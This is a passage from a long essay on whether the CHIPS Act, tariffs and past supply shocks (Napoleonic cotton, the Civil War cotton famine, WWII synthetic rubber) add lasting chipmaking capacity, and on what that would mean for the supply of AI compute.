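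Even with faster grants, the timing would have been awkward. The shortage lasted about two years and a fab takes nearly five to build, so a company that starts building during a shortage will probably finish after it. If the company then cuts back during the glut that follows, it can miss the next boom. Intel seems to have done this. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) says the company cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Samsung's 4-nanometre line in South Korea was also full by late 2025, and CNews reports that Samsung later raised prices for some customers by 10–15%.

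This is a problem for the idea that a crisis leads to more compute. The idea is most plausible if Taiwan's fabs survive, but once they are running again, companies have less reason to finish the new ones. A subsidy that pays part of the cost may not persuade them to finish, particularly if chip prices are falling.

Growing demand for AI chips might keep the projects going. AI accelerators were scarce in 2023 even though most other chips were plentiful, and demand has grown much larger since then. But AI companies may over-order in a shortage, as carmakers did. Wei is confident about demand for the next several years, but he told investors that adding up every customer's forecast would overstate demand.

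### Tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

After 2024 the Trump administration relied more on tariffs than on new grants. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president tax imports that threaten national security, and the administration has used the prospect of chip tariffs under this law to press Taiwanese companies to build in the United States.

In January 2026 the two governments signed a memorandum on investment, and a broader trade agreement followed in February. The headline figures were $250 billion of investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion in credit guarantees. Reports differ on the first figure. HotHardware attributes all of it to TSMC, while TechSpot puts the total for Taiwanese companies at about $150 billion. Taiwan says the $250 billion covers private investment generally.

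Little of this money is a firm commitment. According to 聯合新聞網's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*, reporters asked Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, whether the $250 billion included TSMC's possible Texas fab. She answered that companies plan all these investments themselves and that the economy ministry periodically adds them up. 世界新聞網's *美擬加徵半導體關稅 台政院：續確保台美MOU優惠待遇* reports that in September the ministry counted about $20 billion of additional investment over the previous few months. Credit guarantees commit the guarantor to cover a lender's losses if a borrower fails to repay, so they are not spending either.

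The tariff terms are more definite. The United States will admit Taiwanese chips duty-free up to a quota, which is open to companies that invest there, and charge at most 15% beyond it. It has applied similar terms to car parts and some other goods since May. But it had not announced the chip tariffs by November 26, according to *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* in The Straits Times. The main benefit for chipmakers was therefore protection from a tariff not yet in place.

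Adding the $250 billion to TSMC's $265 billion would also be a mistake. TSMC had pledged $165 billion before the January deal, and its later pledge may count towards the $250 billion. It is too early to tell whether the deal has added capacity, because any fab that resulted from it would probably not start production before the second half of 2030.

### How much of this is for AI?

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made processors for Nvidia's AI accelerators. It also supplies Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, so only part of its output goes to AI.

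Finishing an accelerator in the United States is harder than making its processor there. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's first AI wafer from Arizona had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. In January 2026, TSMC was still seeking a permit for its own packaging plant in Arizona. Until the United States has enough packaging capacity, a blockade of Taiwan would also stop production of most accelerators whose processors come from Arizona.

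High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung are based. Micron is the only large American maker, and its new Boise fabs are not yet producing. UA.News mentions reports that SK Hynix might lease part of Intel's Ohio site to make memory, but neither company has confirmed the reports.

A rough calculation shows how many accelerators a fab could supply. According to Downing, a leading-edge fab that processes about 20,000 wafers a month costs $25–35 billion. Suppose that:

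- each accelerator uses two processor dies of 800 square millimetres, about the size of those in Nvidia's Blackwell chips
- a wafer has room for 64 of these dies
- 70% of the dies work

The fab then processes 240,000 wafers a year. Each wafer yields about 45 working dies, enough for 22 accelerators, so the fab could supply about 5.4 million accelerators a year if it made nothing else. If only 12% of its output went to AI, which was Epoch AI's estimate of AI's share of the world's advanced processor dies in 2025, it would supply about 650,000. Lowering the yield to 50% reduces both figures by more than a quarter.

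Those 5.4 million accelerators would also need memory. Suppose each has eight stacks of HBM with twelve memory dies per stack, or 96 dies in total, and a memory wafer yields 400 working dies. The memory fabs would then have to process about 107,000 wafers a month, more than five times as many as the processor fab. The exact ratio depends on the assumptions, but memory would need far more wafers under any realistic ones. Micron's fabs are therefore at least as important for AI as another processor fab, even though the 2021 shortage and the worry about Taiwan both drew attention to processors.

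### America's share of the world's chips

TechSpot reports that projects already under way should raise American chip capacity by about half by 2030, but that the country would still have only about 10% of world output. If its share starts at around 10%, the rest of the world must also be expanding by about half.

Official and industry forecasts for leading-edge chips are much higher. In 2024 Commerce Secretary Raimondo said the United States was on course to make about 20% of the world's leading-edge processors by 2030. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast a US share of 28% for advanced processors by 2032, but only 14% for chips of all kinds. These figures can all be roughly right because the United States started with almost none of the newest foundry capacity. A handful of fabs can raise its share of leading-edge chips a lot while adding little to its share of all chips, which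 include memory and mature-node chips.

Raimondo's 20% goal now depends mostly on fabs that companies have already started. TSMC's second and third Arizona fabs, Samsung's first fab in Taylor, Texas, and Intel's Fab 62 could all be producing by 2030. The other Texas fab and most of what TSMC pledged in July 2026 could not be producing by then.

The shares also depend on which chips count as leading-edge. The industry association counted all processors made below 10 nanometres. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025, when its only working Arizona fab was making 4-nanometre chips. Its second Arizona fab will make 3-nanometre chips from 2027. If only the newest process counted, the American share would be smaller and would depend heavily on whether Intel and Samsung found enough customers.

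## How much of the new capacity would have been built anyway?

Companies have certainly built fabs with CHIPS Act money, but some of those fabs would exist without it. People who try to work out how many are usually answering one of three questions:

1. Would this company have built the fab at all?
2. Would it have built the fab in the United States?
3. Would the world have had less chip capacity?

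The argument about AI depends on the answer to the third question. AI developers already buy most of their chips from Taiwan, so a new fab gives them more compute only if it raises the world's total chipmaking capacity. The hypothetical cases below show how much the answers can differ.

| What happens after the subsidy | More capacity for the company? | For the US? | For the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
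| TSMC builds an Arizona fab that it would have built there anyway | No | No | No |
| TSMC builds in Arizona instead of Taiwan | No | Yes | No |
| Intel builds an extra fab in Ohio and wins orders from Samsung, which cancels a fab in South Korea | Yes | Yes | No |
| Micron builds an extra fab in Idaho and no rival cuts back | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Officials mostly cared about where fabs were built. Their goal is for the US to make 20% of the world's leading-edge processors by 2030, and moving a fab from Taiwan to the US would raise that share at least as much as adding a new one.

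According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the Department of Commerce sized its awards to get companies to finish their projects. The awards cover between 4.6% and 38.8% of a project's expected capital cost, with a median of 14.2%. For 27 of the 40 subsidised projects, the department also negotiated a share of any unexpectedly high profits. This makes it less likely that taxpayers paid a company far more than it needed to build in America, but it doesn't show whether the company would otherwise have built the same fab in Asia.

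### Counting jobs

The most careful evaluations of the CHIPS Act measure jobs, partly because job figures come out sooner than figures on supply chains. In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) used difference-in-differences. They took the change in chip employment in counties that the Act was likely to help and subtracted the change in counties that it was unlikely to help. The result is the effect of the Act if employment in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

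NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* makes two comparisons. The first, between 149 counties with chip facilities and 752 counties with other high-tech employers, shows a gain of 110 chip jobs per affected county. The second, between 83 counties with fabs and 66 that had chip facilities but no fab, shows a gain of 180. Both are increases of about 12%. Multiplying the gains by the number of affected counties gives roughly 15,000–16,000 jobs nationally, or 30,000–45,000 with suppliers and construction included. The estimate is not very stable, since Center for Political Economy's *Study shows positive impacts of the CHIPS Act (Brookings Institution)* (2025) reports a range of about 42,000–54,000 from an earlier draft.

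Chip employment began to rise around June 2021, when the Senate passed its first version of the CHIPS Act, and most of the growth had happened by the time Biden signed the Act 14 months later. The government didn't finalise its first major grants until late 2024. Erten and colleagues conclude that companies hired because they expected subsidies. They also point out that shares in chipmakers with American plants beat the market the day after senators filed the bill.

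Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, a Harvard economist who commented on the paper, doubts that the comparisons achieve much. He points out in *Comments and Discussion* (2025) that the comparison counties never had more than 3,000 chip jobs between them, while the whole country had about 185,000. These counties had few chip jobs to lose and gained few, so subtracting their change from the change in chip counties makes almost no difference. The result is roughly the average growth in chip counties, whatever caused it. County records also leave out about a quarter of the country's chip jobs, because the government withholds figures that might identify a single employer.

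In a different comparison, he found that chip employment did grow unusually fast for a high-tech industry, but the 2021 shortage could explain that. German chip employment followed much the same path as American chip employment, at least after he removed some jumps caused by reclassifying factories. It was flat in 2019 and 2020, rose from the spring of 2021 through 2022, and fell in 2024.

The authors reply in the paper that a county can serve as a comparison even if it starts with few chip jobs, since a company could always open a plant there. In the discussion at Brookings, where they presented the work, Verhoogen said that chips were already scarce in January 2021, five months before the hiring began, and that the second comparison gives similar results to the first. The similar results don't help much, because the counties without fabs had almost no chip jobs either.

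Erten and her co-authors compared counties that already had a chip industry and whose companies later won CHIPS Act awards with chip counties whose companies did not. Employment rose more in the first group, although the difference was smaller than in their main results. If that holds up, the Act probably did cause some of the hiring.

Verhoogen has since gone further, saying in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that the results show "companies aren't simply getting money to do something they would've done anyway". The results may show this about hiring in America, but a company that hires in Arizona instead of Taiwan has also changed its behaviour, and the world gets no more chips. John Sabelhaus, an economist at the Brookings discussion, asked whether the Act had reduced chip jobs overseas. This was the closest anyone came to asking about the world total, and the published discussion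 contains no answer.

Chodorow-Reich suggests that both sides may be partly right. On this reading, the shortage forced chipmakers to expand somewhere, and the promise of subsidies led them to do it in the United States. The 15,000 jobs would then be a gain for American workers without any increase in the supply of chips.

### Jobs are not chips

Pinelopi Goldberg, who also commented on the paper, thinks jobs are the wrong way to judge the Act. She would ask whether the fabs are making chips, how advanced the chips are and what they cost. She notes that almost all of the national gain in chip employment had disappeared by February 2025, as Intel laid people off.

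Maricopa County, Arizona, where TSMC and Intel have both built fabs, is an example of how little we can learn about output from job numbers. *Where the CHIPS Fall* (Wu and Liu, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper, studies employment there using a refined version of the same method, called synthetic difference-in-differences. For each industry, Wu and Liu picked the 40 most similar counties that had not received large chip investments, and weighted them so that their combined employment followed Maricopa's as closely as possible before TSMC broke ground in April 2021. They used the weighted average to estimate what Maricopa's employment would have been without the new fabs.

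Chip manufacturing employment in the real county showed no measurable net change. It averaged 2% below the stand-in over the whole period and 7% below in 2025, a gap of about 1,300 jobs, but both differences could be due to chance. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people by early 2025, while Intel was cutting staff. Construction gained about 9,700 jobs and suppliers gained about 7,100, mostly in wholesale trade and technical services.

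Two new leading-edge fabs started production in the county during the same years, but anyone who looked only at chip manufacturing jobs would have missed them. Fabs need few workers for their cost. Wu and Liu report that chipmakers invest about $100,000 a year per employee, six times the average for American manufacturing. National job figures mislead in the opposite direction, because employment rose in 2021 and 2022, before any fab the Act paid for could have made a chip.

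Job figures can still suggest when companies started to expect subsidies, and construction jobs show where companies are building. In Maricopa, employment in non-residential building was 33% higher than in the stand-in county. But Wu and Liu measure from 16 months before the Act became law, so they are measuring the effect of the investment. They don't try to estimate how much of that investment the Act caused.

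### What would it take to move a fab?

The second question, whether a company would have built in the United States, depends on how much more an American site costs. Zhuo and Tiew, in *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, estimated this with a structural model, a mathematical description of company behavior fitted to real data. They used quarterly records of individual fabs and a sample of foundry orders from 2004 to 2015, a calmer period for chip policy. In the model, customers collect bids from foundries and choose among them based on price and location.

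They then calculated what would have happened if TSMC had built Fab 14, a large fab in Taiwan, in the United States instead. It would have needed $1.2 billion more investment, which subsidies as generous as those in the CHIPS Act could roughly cover. But TSMC would also have earned $1.6–1.8 billion less profit from the fab, because of higher running costs and weaker competitiveness. Most of that loss comes late in the fab's life. When its technology is new, few rivals can match it and American customers are close by. As the technology ages, more foundries can offer it, much of the remaining demand is in Asia, and an expensive fab loses orders.

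By these estimates, TSMC had little reason to build in the United States without help, and even subsidies on the scale of the CHIPS Act might not have been enough. But with a US import tariff that the authors consider conservative, TSMC earns $5.9 billion more by moving the fab than by leaving it in Taiwan. This fits the history reasonably well. TSMC asked for support before it agreed to build in Arizona, and it made its largest pledges after the Trump administration began threatening tariffs.

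But the model can't be used to answer the third question, because its customers need a fixed number of chips. When TSMC moves the fab, some orders go to different foundries and the number of chips stays the same. Zhuo and Tiew cite a 2020 industry report that seems to rest on a similar assumption. It forecast that a $50 billion subsidy would bring 19 new fabs to the United States, which would capture an additional 24% of the capacity the world needed to add by 2030. In that forecast, the subsidy changes where the capacity is built but not the total, which depends on the world's needs.

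### The AI boom

Comparing chip factories before and after the CHIPS Act can't isolate its effect, because demand for AI chips took off at almost the same time. Dan Kim, the CHIPS office's former chief economist, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS* that few people were thinking about AI when the Act passed. Verhoogen is right that the AI boom came too late to explain the hiring of 2021 and 2022, but it is an obvious explanation for most of the construction since then.

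The two men who ran the CHIPS office disagree about how much credit the Act deserves. Mike Schmidt, the office's director, told ChinaTalk that a massive worldwide buildout of fabs "was inevitable once the AI boom really took off". He thinks the Act helped decide where the fabs went. Todd Fisher, the office's chief investment officer, said the American buildout was "definitely not baked in" and that the Act sped it up. He had expected the chip industry to reach a trillion dollars in annual sales by perhaps 2030, but now expects it to do so in 2026.

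These views can be reconciled because Schmidt is talking about the world, while Fisher is talking about the United States and describes the task as shifting a business and its supply chains there from abroad. Schmidt's view deserves extra weight because it goes against his interest. As a former director of the programme, he would presumably like to say that it gave the world more chips, but on the third question he comes close to saying that it didn't.

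The timing of individual projects also suggests that customers matter more than grants. Intel won the largest grant, $7.9 billion, but its Ohio fabs are behind schedule because it lacks customers. Demand from American customers sped up Samsung's and TSMC's fabs. The Congressional Research Service finds that customer demand appeared to shape some projects' timelines. Fisher says the office could not create demand and had to urge companies such as Apple and Nvidia to buy American chips. He thinks chipmakers expand aggressively only when they see real demand, which exists now but did not in 2022.

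TSMC's plans have grown far more than the grants can explain. Its $6.6 billion grant is about 2.5% of the $265 billion it has now pledged in Arizona. AI demand is probably the main reason for the growth, but the tax credit and the threat of tariffs give TSMC reasons to build the fabs in Arizona.

Memory is a useful comparison because it became scarce in 2025 and 2026, after the government had settled its main awards. By early 2026, Fisher was pointing to daily newspaper stories about the shortage. Micron's grants, which GAO puts at $6.4 billion, again come to about 2.5% of what the company now plans to spend in the United States. Micron chose its Idaho and New York sites long before the shortage, so the shortage can't explain the whole plan. But the high prices that come with a shortage give Micron a reason to build whether or not Congress acts.

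The boom also weakens the argument that a future crisis could speed up AI in the long run. If AI demand alone leads chipmakers to build at this rate, capacity would grow quickly without a crisis, and new subsidies would have to add fabs beyond those chipmakers would build anyway.

### The best case that subsidies add capacity

Subsidies make fabs cheaper, which usually leads companies to build more of them. But a subsidy for an American fab lowers the cost of adding to the world's capacity only if it exceeds the extra cost of building in the United States.

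Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fab costs 100 units over ten years in Taiwan and that half of any fab's ten-year cost is investment. At a premium of 25–50%, the same fab costs 125–150 in the United States. A 35% tax credit and a grant worth 10% of the investment would return 28–34 of that, leaving 97–116. At the low end, the American fab is slightly cheaper than the Taiwanese one, and companies might build a few more fabs than they would have without the subsidy. At the high end, the whole subsidy goes toward the extra cost of building in the United States and doesn't fully cover it.

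Grants can also come with conditions. Fisher told ChinaTalk that a tax credit leaves companies to do what they were going to do, whereas his office could use its grants to insist on another fab. It also used them to attract advanced packaging, which wasn't under discussion for the first year or so. More packaging could matter a lot for AI, because packaging has been scarcer than processor wafers. But companies may have built less packaging elsewhere as a result, and nobody has shown otherwise.

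Subsidies might also make companies start earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*, the 35% credit is available only for projects that begin construction before December 31, 2026. Samsung planned to break ground on its second Texas fab in November, shortly before the deadline. Construction of TSMC's possible Texas fab is due to begin in 2027, which would be too late unless Congress extends the deadline. If a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month opens a year early, the world gets 240,000 extra wafers, but after that year global capacity is no higher than it would have been anyway.

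Starting fabs earlier may have mattered most during the glut of 2023. Samsung began its first Taylor fab in 2022, and TSMC announced its second Arizona fab that December, before either could have known how large AI demand would become. Without the prospect of subsidies, they might have waited until they could see that demand. A fab started in 2024 would not open until about 2029, so the Act may have given AI developers some capacity two years sooner. This seems to me the most plausible way the subsidies added compute. It is compatible with Schmidt's view that the buildout was inevitable, because the subsidies could still have made it happen sooner. But the argument fails if, without the subsidies, TSMC would have spent the same money on fabs in Taiwan in the meantime.

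Finally, subsidies may keep more foundries in business. In Zhuo and Tiew's model, a foundry with no rival for an order charges the most the customer will pay, while a foundry with rivals can charge only a little more than the next-best foundry's costs. Customers in the model buy the same number of chips either way, but real customers would probably buy more at lower prices. If American support lets Intel become a serious rival to TSMC, AI developers could gain much more than the output of Intel's own fabs, because TSMC would be under pressure to lower its prices.

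John Haltiwanger, another economist at the Brookings discussion, said preliminary data linked the rise in chip employment to fewer plants closing. He wondered whether the Act was keeping businesses open that would otherwise have failed. A plant that stays open adds as much to total capacity as a new one of the same size, but a struggling old plant is unlikely to make AI chips.

### The best case that they don't

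Chipmaking is cheaper in large clusters, and subsidies that spread it across more countries give up some of that advantage. Zhuo and Tiew estimate that TSMC's running costs per chip were about 9% lower in Taiwan than they would have been at the same fab in North America. Part of the problem, Wu and Liu explain, is that specialised suppliers move production only once local fabs are large enough to justify the expense. Until then, the fabs import much of what they need. Arizona's imports of chemicals, metal products and machinery from Taiwan have risen since 2021 relative to other states'. Once suppliers do move, the industry or its subsidisers are paying for two sets of supplier plants where one might have been enough.

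New fabs also take longer to start producing chips than expansions of existing ones. Thomas Caulfield, then head of the American foundry GlobalFoundries, said in 2022 that it was better to expand existing fabs, because of economies of scale and "the ability to bring capacity online quicker". If that is also true of TSMC, a government that persuades it to build in Arizona instead of expanding in Taiwan could leave the world with fewer chips for a few years.

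Subsidised fabs may also displace others, because a chipmaker can raise only limited money and won't build twice for the same customers. Intel dropped its planned fabs in Germany in 2025 while it kept building in Arizona and Ohio, which is roughly the pattern displacement would produce. But Intel was losing money and had too few customers, so it might have cancelled the German fabs anyway. No study has yet traced which foreign projects the CHIPS Act displaced, if any.

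In a boom, the most serious objection is that chipmakers everywhere draw on the same toolmakers and engineers. If toolmakers can't produce more machines, a subsidy mainly changes which fabs get them. Goldberg similarly doubts that the Act could have increased the number of engineers in chipmaking in the short run without taking them from other work, and notes that some came to Arizona from TSMC in Taiwan. Stiglitz agreed that the large wage increases in his own results suggested crowding out. These limits ease over time, as toolmakers expand and universities train more engineers.

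There is fairly good evidence that subsidies relocate chipmaking capacity, but little that they add to it. My guess is that the CHIPS Act moved a lot of capacity to the United States and added a little to the world's total, mostly by getting some fabs started during the glut. A subsidy adds the most capacity when chipmakers would otherwise hold back, as they did in 2023. If chip supplies from Taiwan were cut off, the surviving chipmakers would already have strong reasons to build as fast as they could get machines, so more money might do little to speed them up.

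## Did earlier blockades and cutoffs leave lasting industrial capacity?

The CHIPS Act is too recent to show whether capacity built in response to a shock lasts. Wars and blockades have cut industries off from imports before, and economists have followed some of those industries for decades. New capacity often outlasted the crisis, but economists can usually show only that one region gained. The main exception is the American synthetic rubber program of the Second World War, which probably left the world with more capacity. It had several advantages that a chip program would lack.

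### French cotton during the Napoleonic Wars

In 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, machines that spin several cotton threads at once, and France had about 900. War disrupted trade between the two countries from 1803 to 1815, and in 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the Continent. British merchants smuggled them in, mostly through southern Europe, where the British navy was stronger. Northern France became much harder for British goods to reach, while the south stayed about as exposed to British competition as before.

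Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this accident of geography to test whether temporary protection can build an industry. In the 2015 working paper version, she measured protection by how much longer the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district) became. A kilometre by sea counted as 0.15 kilometres by land, since shipping was cheaper. The average route lengthened from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She compared the number of spindles, the parts that twist the thread, in 1803 and 1812 across 88 departments.

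The better-protected departments added far more spindles. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of protection is associated with an increase about equal to the average department's entire capacity in 1812. The two largest spinning departments were near Lyon before the wars and on the Channel coast by 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which relied less on trade with Britain, show no such shift, so the north was probably not just doing better in general.

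The lead also lasted. For each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had two or three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The wartime machines can't explain this, because a jenny wore out in about ten years. A likelier explanation is learning by doing, in which people get better at making something by making it and some of what they learn spreads to nearby firms. In the working paper, firms in departments with more spinning also produced more per worker in 1840.

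Those multiples largely reflect the growth of the whole French industry. The number of spindles in France tripled between 1812 and 1840 and had grown almost fivefold by 1887, so the protected regions roughly kept their share. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the statistical link between protection and spindles in 1812 is fairly weak by a common rule of thumb. The wider benefit faded sooner, as protected regions had more industrial output per person in 1860 but not by 1896.

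France as a whole seems to have gained too. It went from being a net importer of cotton goods to a net exporter, and in 1850 it still had a much larger spinning industry than most of the Continent. But mills in the south-west went bankrupt during the wars, and British exports to northern Europe fell by about two-thirds at the worst point. Juhász compares French regions, so the study can't show whether the world ended up with more spinning capacity.

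Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, points out that protection continued after the blockade, with France banning British textiles until 1860. In the late 1850s, French spinners still produced only about 40% as much per worker as British ones. French yarn and cloth cost about 25% more, even though wages were more than a third lower. Juhász replied that it was hard to see how France would otherwise have moved into factory production so early. It can be true both that France got a large cotton industry decades sooner than it might have and that its customers paid higher prices for it. In a chip crisis, AI developers would be the customers paying more.

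### British cotton during the American Civil War

In 1860 British mills bought 77% of their raw cotton from the United States. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, and British output of cotton goods fell by as much as half. The main alternative was Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had small seeds that existing machines couldn't remove without damaging the fibres.

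Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, shows that British inventors quickly turned to this problem. In the 2014 manuscript of the article, he compares patents for three kinds of machine needed for Indian cotton with patents for 19 other kinds used to prepare and spin fibres. The three kinds made up 4–6% of all these patents before the war and more than 15% at the peak in 1863. Their patents roughly tripled relative to the others. Because he compares so few kinds of machine, the result is only just statistically significant on his most cautious test.

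The inventions seem to have worked. Hanlon roughly estimates that mills wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 but only about 16–18% by 1866–1868. One machine maker, Dobson & Barlow, went through four designs of cotton gin in four years, having apparently made none before the war. It also took orders to alter more than a thousand carding machines, which clean and straighten the fibres. Altering existing machines was quicker than designing new ones.

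But the burst of invention ended soon after the shortage did. By 1867 the three kinds of machine were back to 6% of patents. India kept some of its gains as a supplier, partly because the Suez Canal had opened a shorter route to the Continent, and it went on exporting large amounts of cotton until a drought in 1876.

The British government did little beyond supporting the unemployed and paying for some public works, so this case shows how an industry adapts without subsidies. Hanlon (2016), in *Temporary Shocks and Persistent Effects in Urban Economies*, finds that cotton imports and textile production soon returned to their original growth paths. His figures don't suggest that they rose above those paths for long enough to make up for the lost years.

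The cotton towns did worse. Their populations had been growing by 20–22% a decade before the war, but from 1861 to 1871 their growth fell 8–14 percentage points behind that of other British cities. Nearby towns with similar industries took in some of the workers who left. Growth in the cotton towns then returned to its old rate but never exceeded it, so they were still smaller in 1901 than they would otherwise have been. To reach a crossover date, a city or industry has to grow faster than it did before the shock.

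### Synthetic rubber

The American rubber program is the best historical case of a government replacing a lost import. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) recounts that by April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of the country's natural rubber, most of which went into tyres. The government had started a stockpile in 1939, but it was far too small, according to *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo 1958). In 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee, which the government had asked to study the shortage, expected synthetic rubber to reach full production only in 1944. It estimated that there was enough scrap to run the rubber recycling plants at full capacity for 18 months.

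The factories needed butadiene, a gas that manufacturers could make from petroleum or alcohol. PSLC, a website about polymers, gives the yearly output of the main synthetic rubber. The dates for the large butadiene plants come from Field, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026).

| Year | Synthetic rubber (tons) | Large butadiene plants |
|---|---|---|
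| 1942 | 3,721 | None finished |
| 1943 | 182,259 | Three alcohol-based plants open |
| 1944 | 670,268 | Three largest petroleum-based plants start production |
| 1945 | 756,042 | Both kinds in production |

Output grew this fast partly because the chemistry was already known. The German company I.G. Farben had developed the main type of synthetic rubber, Buna S, before the war. In March 1942 the American government and the rubber companies agreed on a single recipe, so the companies didn't have to wait for a better one or compete to find it.

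Public ownership removed another obstacle, because a private investor would have worried that cheap natural rubber would return after the war and ruin the business. The government paid for the plants, and companies such as Goodyear and Firestone designed and ran them. The government also controlled scarce materials and could direct them to the plants. At Institute, West Virginia, nearly 7,000 men worked twelve-hour days, seven days a week. The rubber units there started running seven months after construction began, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, while a leading-edge American fab takes nearly five years.

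The US synthetic rubber program was expensive. NIST, the government's standards agency, says the country spent as much on rubber as on the atomic bomb, though that seems too high for the plants alone. Time's wartime article *Rubber Toward a Triumph* put the price of synthetic rubber at 36 cents a pound, against about 10 cents for natural rubber in peacetime. Manufacturers also had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost every product.

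Field doubts that the United States needed petroleum-based butadiene to win the war. The three big alcohol plants produced far more butadiene than their designers had planned, while the largest petroleum plants opened late and produced less than planned. But the petroleum plants were much cheaper to run, which made them better suited to peacetime. By Time's figures, the corn for a pound of rubber cost 14 cents, and the gasoline at most one cent.

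The U.S. government kept the main synthetic rubber plants for about a decade after the war. During that time it required manufacturers to use some synthetic rubber, because it feared another cutoff. It then sold the plants to private companies, including two to Goodyear. Streb, who compared the American and German programs, finds that companies would not make Buna S, a synthetic rubber, without guaranteed prices and sales, because natural rubber was so cheap.

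America's wartime synthetic rubber industry is the strongest precedent for the argument that a crisis can leave more capacity than there would otherwise have been. Most of Southeast Asia's rubber trees survived the war, so afterwards the world had both the old supply and the new one. Without the war, hardly anyone would have built plants to make three-quarters of a million tons a year of synthetic rubber that cost more than three times as much as natural rubber. Nearly all of the American capacity was therefore additional, at least at first. The equivalent for chips would be a blockade that left Taiwan's fabs intact, followed by a government program to build new ones and find customers for them.

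Streb also found that the results depended on the form of support. American companies worked under cost-plus contracts, which covered their costs and added a profit, and they improved their efficiency less than I.G. Farben, which had to sell at fixed prices. The American companies also had to share patents with each other, so they held back their more advanced inventions. A chip program that covered every cost overrun might get fabs built quickly but leave them too expensive to compete later.

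### Capacity that didn't last or didn't pay

The oil shocks of the 1970s led to a similar program with a worse result. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to finance plants that would make fuel from coal and oil shale. The plants made sense only if oil stayed expensive, but prices fell, and Congress abolished the corporation within six years. The government had guaranteed loans for a large plant in North Dakota that made gas from coal. Its owners defaulted about a year after it opened. The government took a heavy loss, but the plant kept running under a new owner, which shows that capacity can survive when the investment behind it fails.

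After the oil shocks, learning to use less energy worked better than making more fuel. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, find that energy-saving technology advanced rapidly in the United States once the shocks hit. Companies could barely replace energy with labour or equipment in the short run, but they could do so substantially in the long run. AI developers might likewise respond to a chip shortage by getting more out of each chip. Those efficiency gains could speed up AI after the crisis, but they would come from the shortage rather than from subsidised fabs.

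Even a very large shock may not move an industry permanently. Hanlon contrasts his cotton towns with research by Donald Davis and David Weinstein, who found that large temporary shocks had little long-run effect on city size. Their best-known example is the bombing of Japan in the Second World War, after which most of the damaged cities regained their former importance. If Taiwan has similarly durable advantages in chipmaking, such as its suppliers and experienced engineers, companies could rebuild there after a war and let the fabs built elsewhere during the emergency decline.

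A rush to produce more does not always make an industry more efficient. Rockoff's *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* reports Field's finding that American productivity fell during the Second World War, contrary to the usual story of a production miracle. It fell partly because manufacturers had switched to products they had little experience making. They improved somewhat in 1943, but productivity fell again in 1944 and 1945 as the mix of products kept changing. Much of what workers had learned about building tanks and bombers was also of little use after the war.

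### Why successes are easier to find

People who want to justify an industrial policy tend to look for precedents that worked. *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*, an essay in American Affairs, calls the program a triumph and presents it as a model for securing critical minerals today. The plants did supply the rubber, but Field's account of the same years focuses on a shortage that seriously endangered the military and that the government could have eased by stockpiling more or starting earlier.

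Many failures are harder to see because an industry that waits out a shortage, or relies on stockpiles until trade resumes, leaves no new factories to study. A list of crises that led to famous factories would therefore make crises look much more productive than they are.

Academic studies avoid only part of this problem. Juhász's comparison includes southern departments that lost their mills, so she isn't just counting successes within France, but the case itself is unusual. She looked so far back partly because the recent record was mixed. Industrial policy coincided with spectacular growth in South Korea and Taiwan but with stagnation in Latin America, she told the American Economic Association for *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018). She and Hanlon both studied very large shocks that had little to do with the industry's own prospects. That independence makes their estimates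 more believable, but smaller or shorter crises could have much weaker effects.

### What would make new chip capacity last?

**Length of protection.** French spinners had about ten years of wartime disruption to get established, and then 45 years of import bans. They could also start small. A jenny originally cost about seven weeks' wages, and most of the growth in the first years of the wars came from new firms. Leading-edge chipmaking requires a fab, and one started during a six-month blockade of Taiwan would open years after the blockade ended. Governments would have to keep supporting it after Taiwanese chips became available again. China's chipmakers are closer to the French spinners' position, because American export controls have kept the best foreign chips from their customers for years.

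Chipmakers depend heavily on learning by doing. When a fab starts using a new process, many of its chips are defective, and engineers find out why by running the process and correcting it. But chipmakers can also gain this experience without a crisis. TSMC has sent engineers from Taiwan to Arizona, whereas in Napoleon's time Britain banned its skilled workers from emigrating. Juhász makes a similar point about modern multinationals, which can move technology and people around the world much more easily.

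She also argues that infant-industry protection (temporary shelter for a new industry) works only in countries behind the technological frontier. The United States only partly fits that description, because its companies lead the world in designing AI chips but its foundries are behind TSMC. Intel probably has the most to gain, because it has few outside customers to practise on. A long cutoff would force some of TSMC's customers to try Intel, and they might stay once their designs worked well there. That would be the nearest chip equivalent to what happened in northern France.

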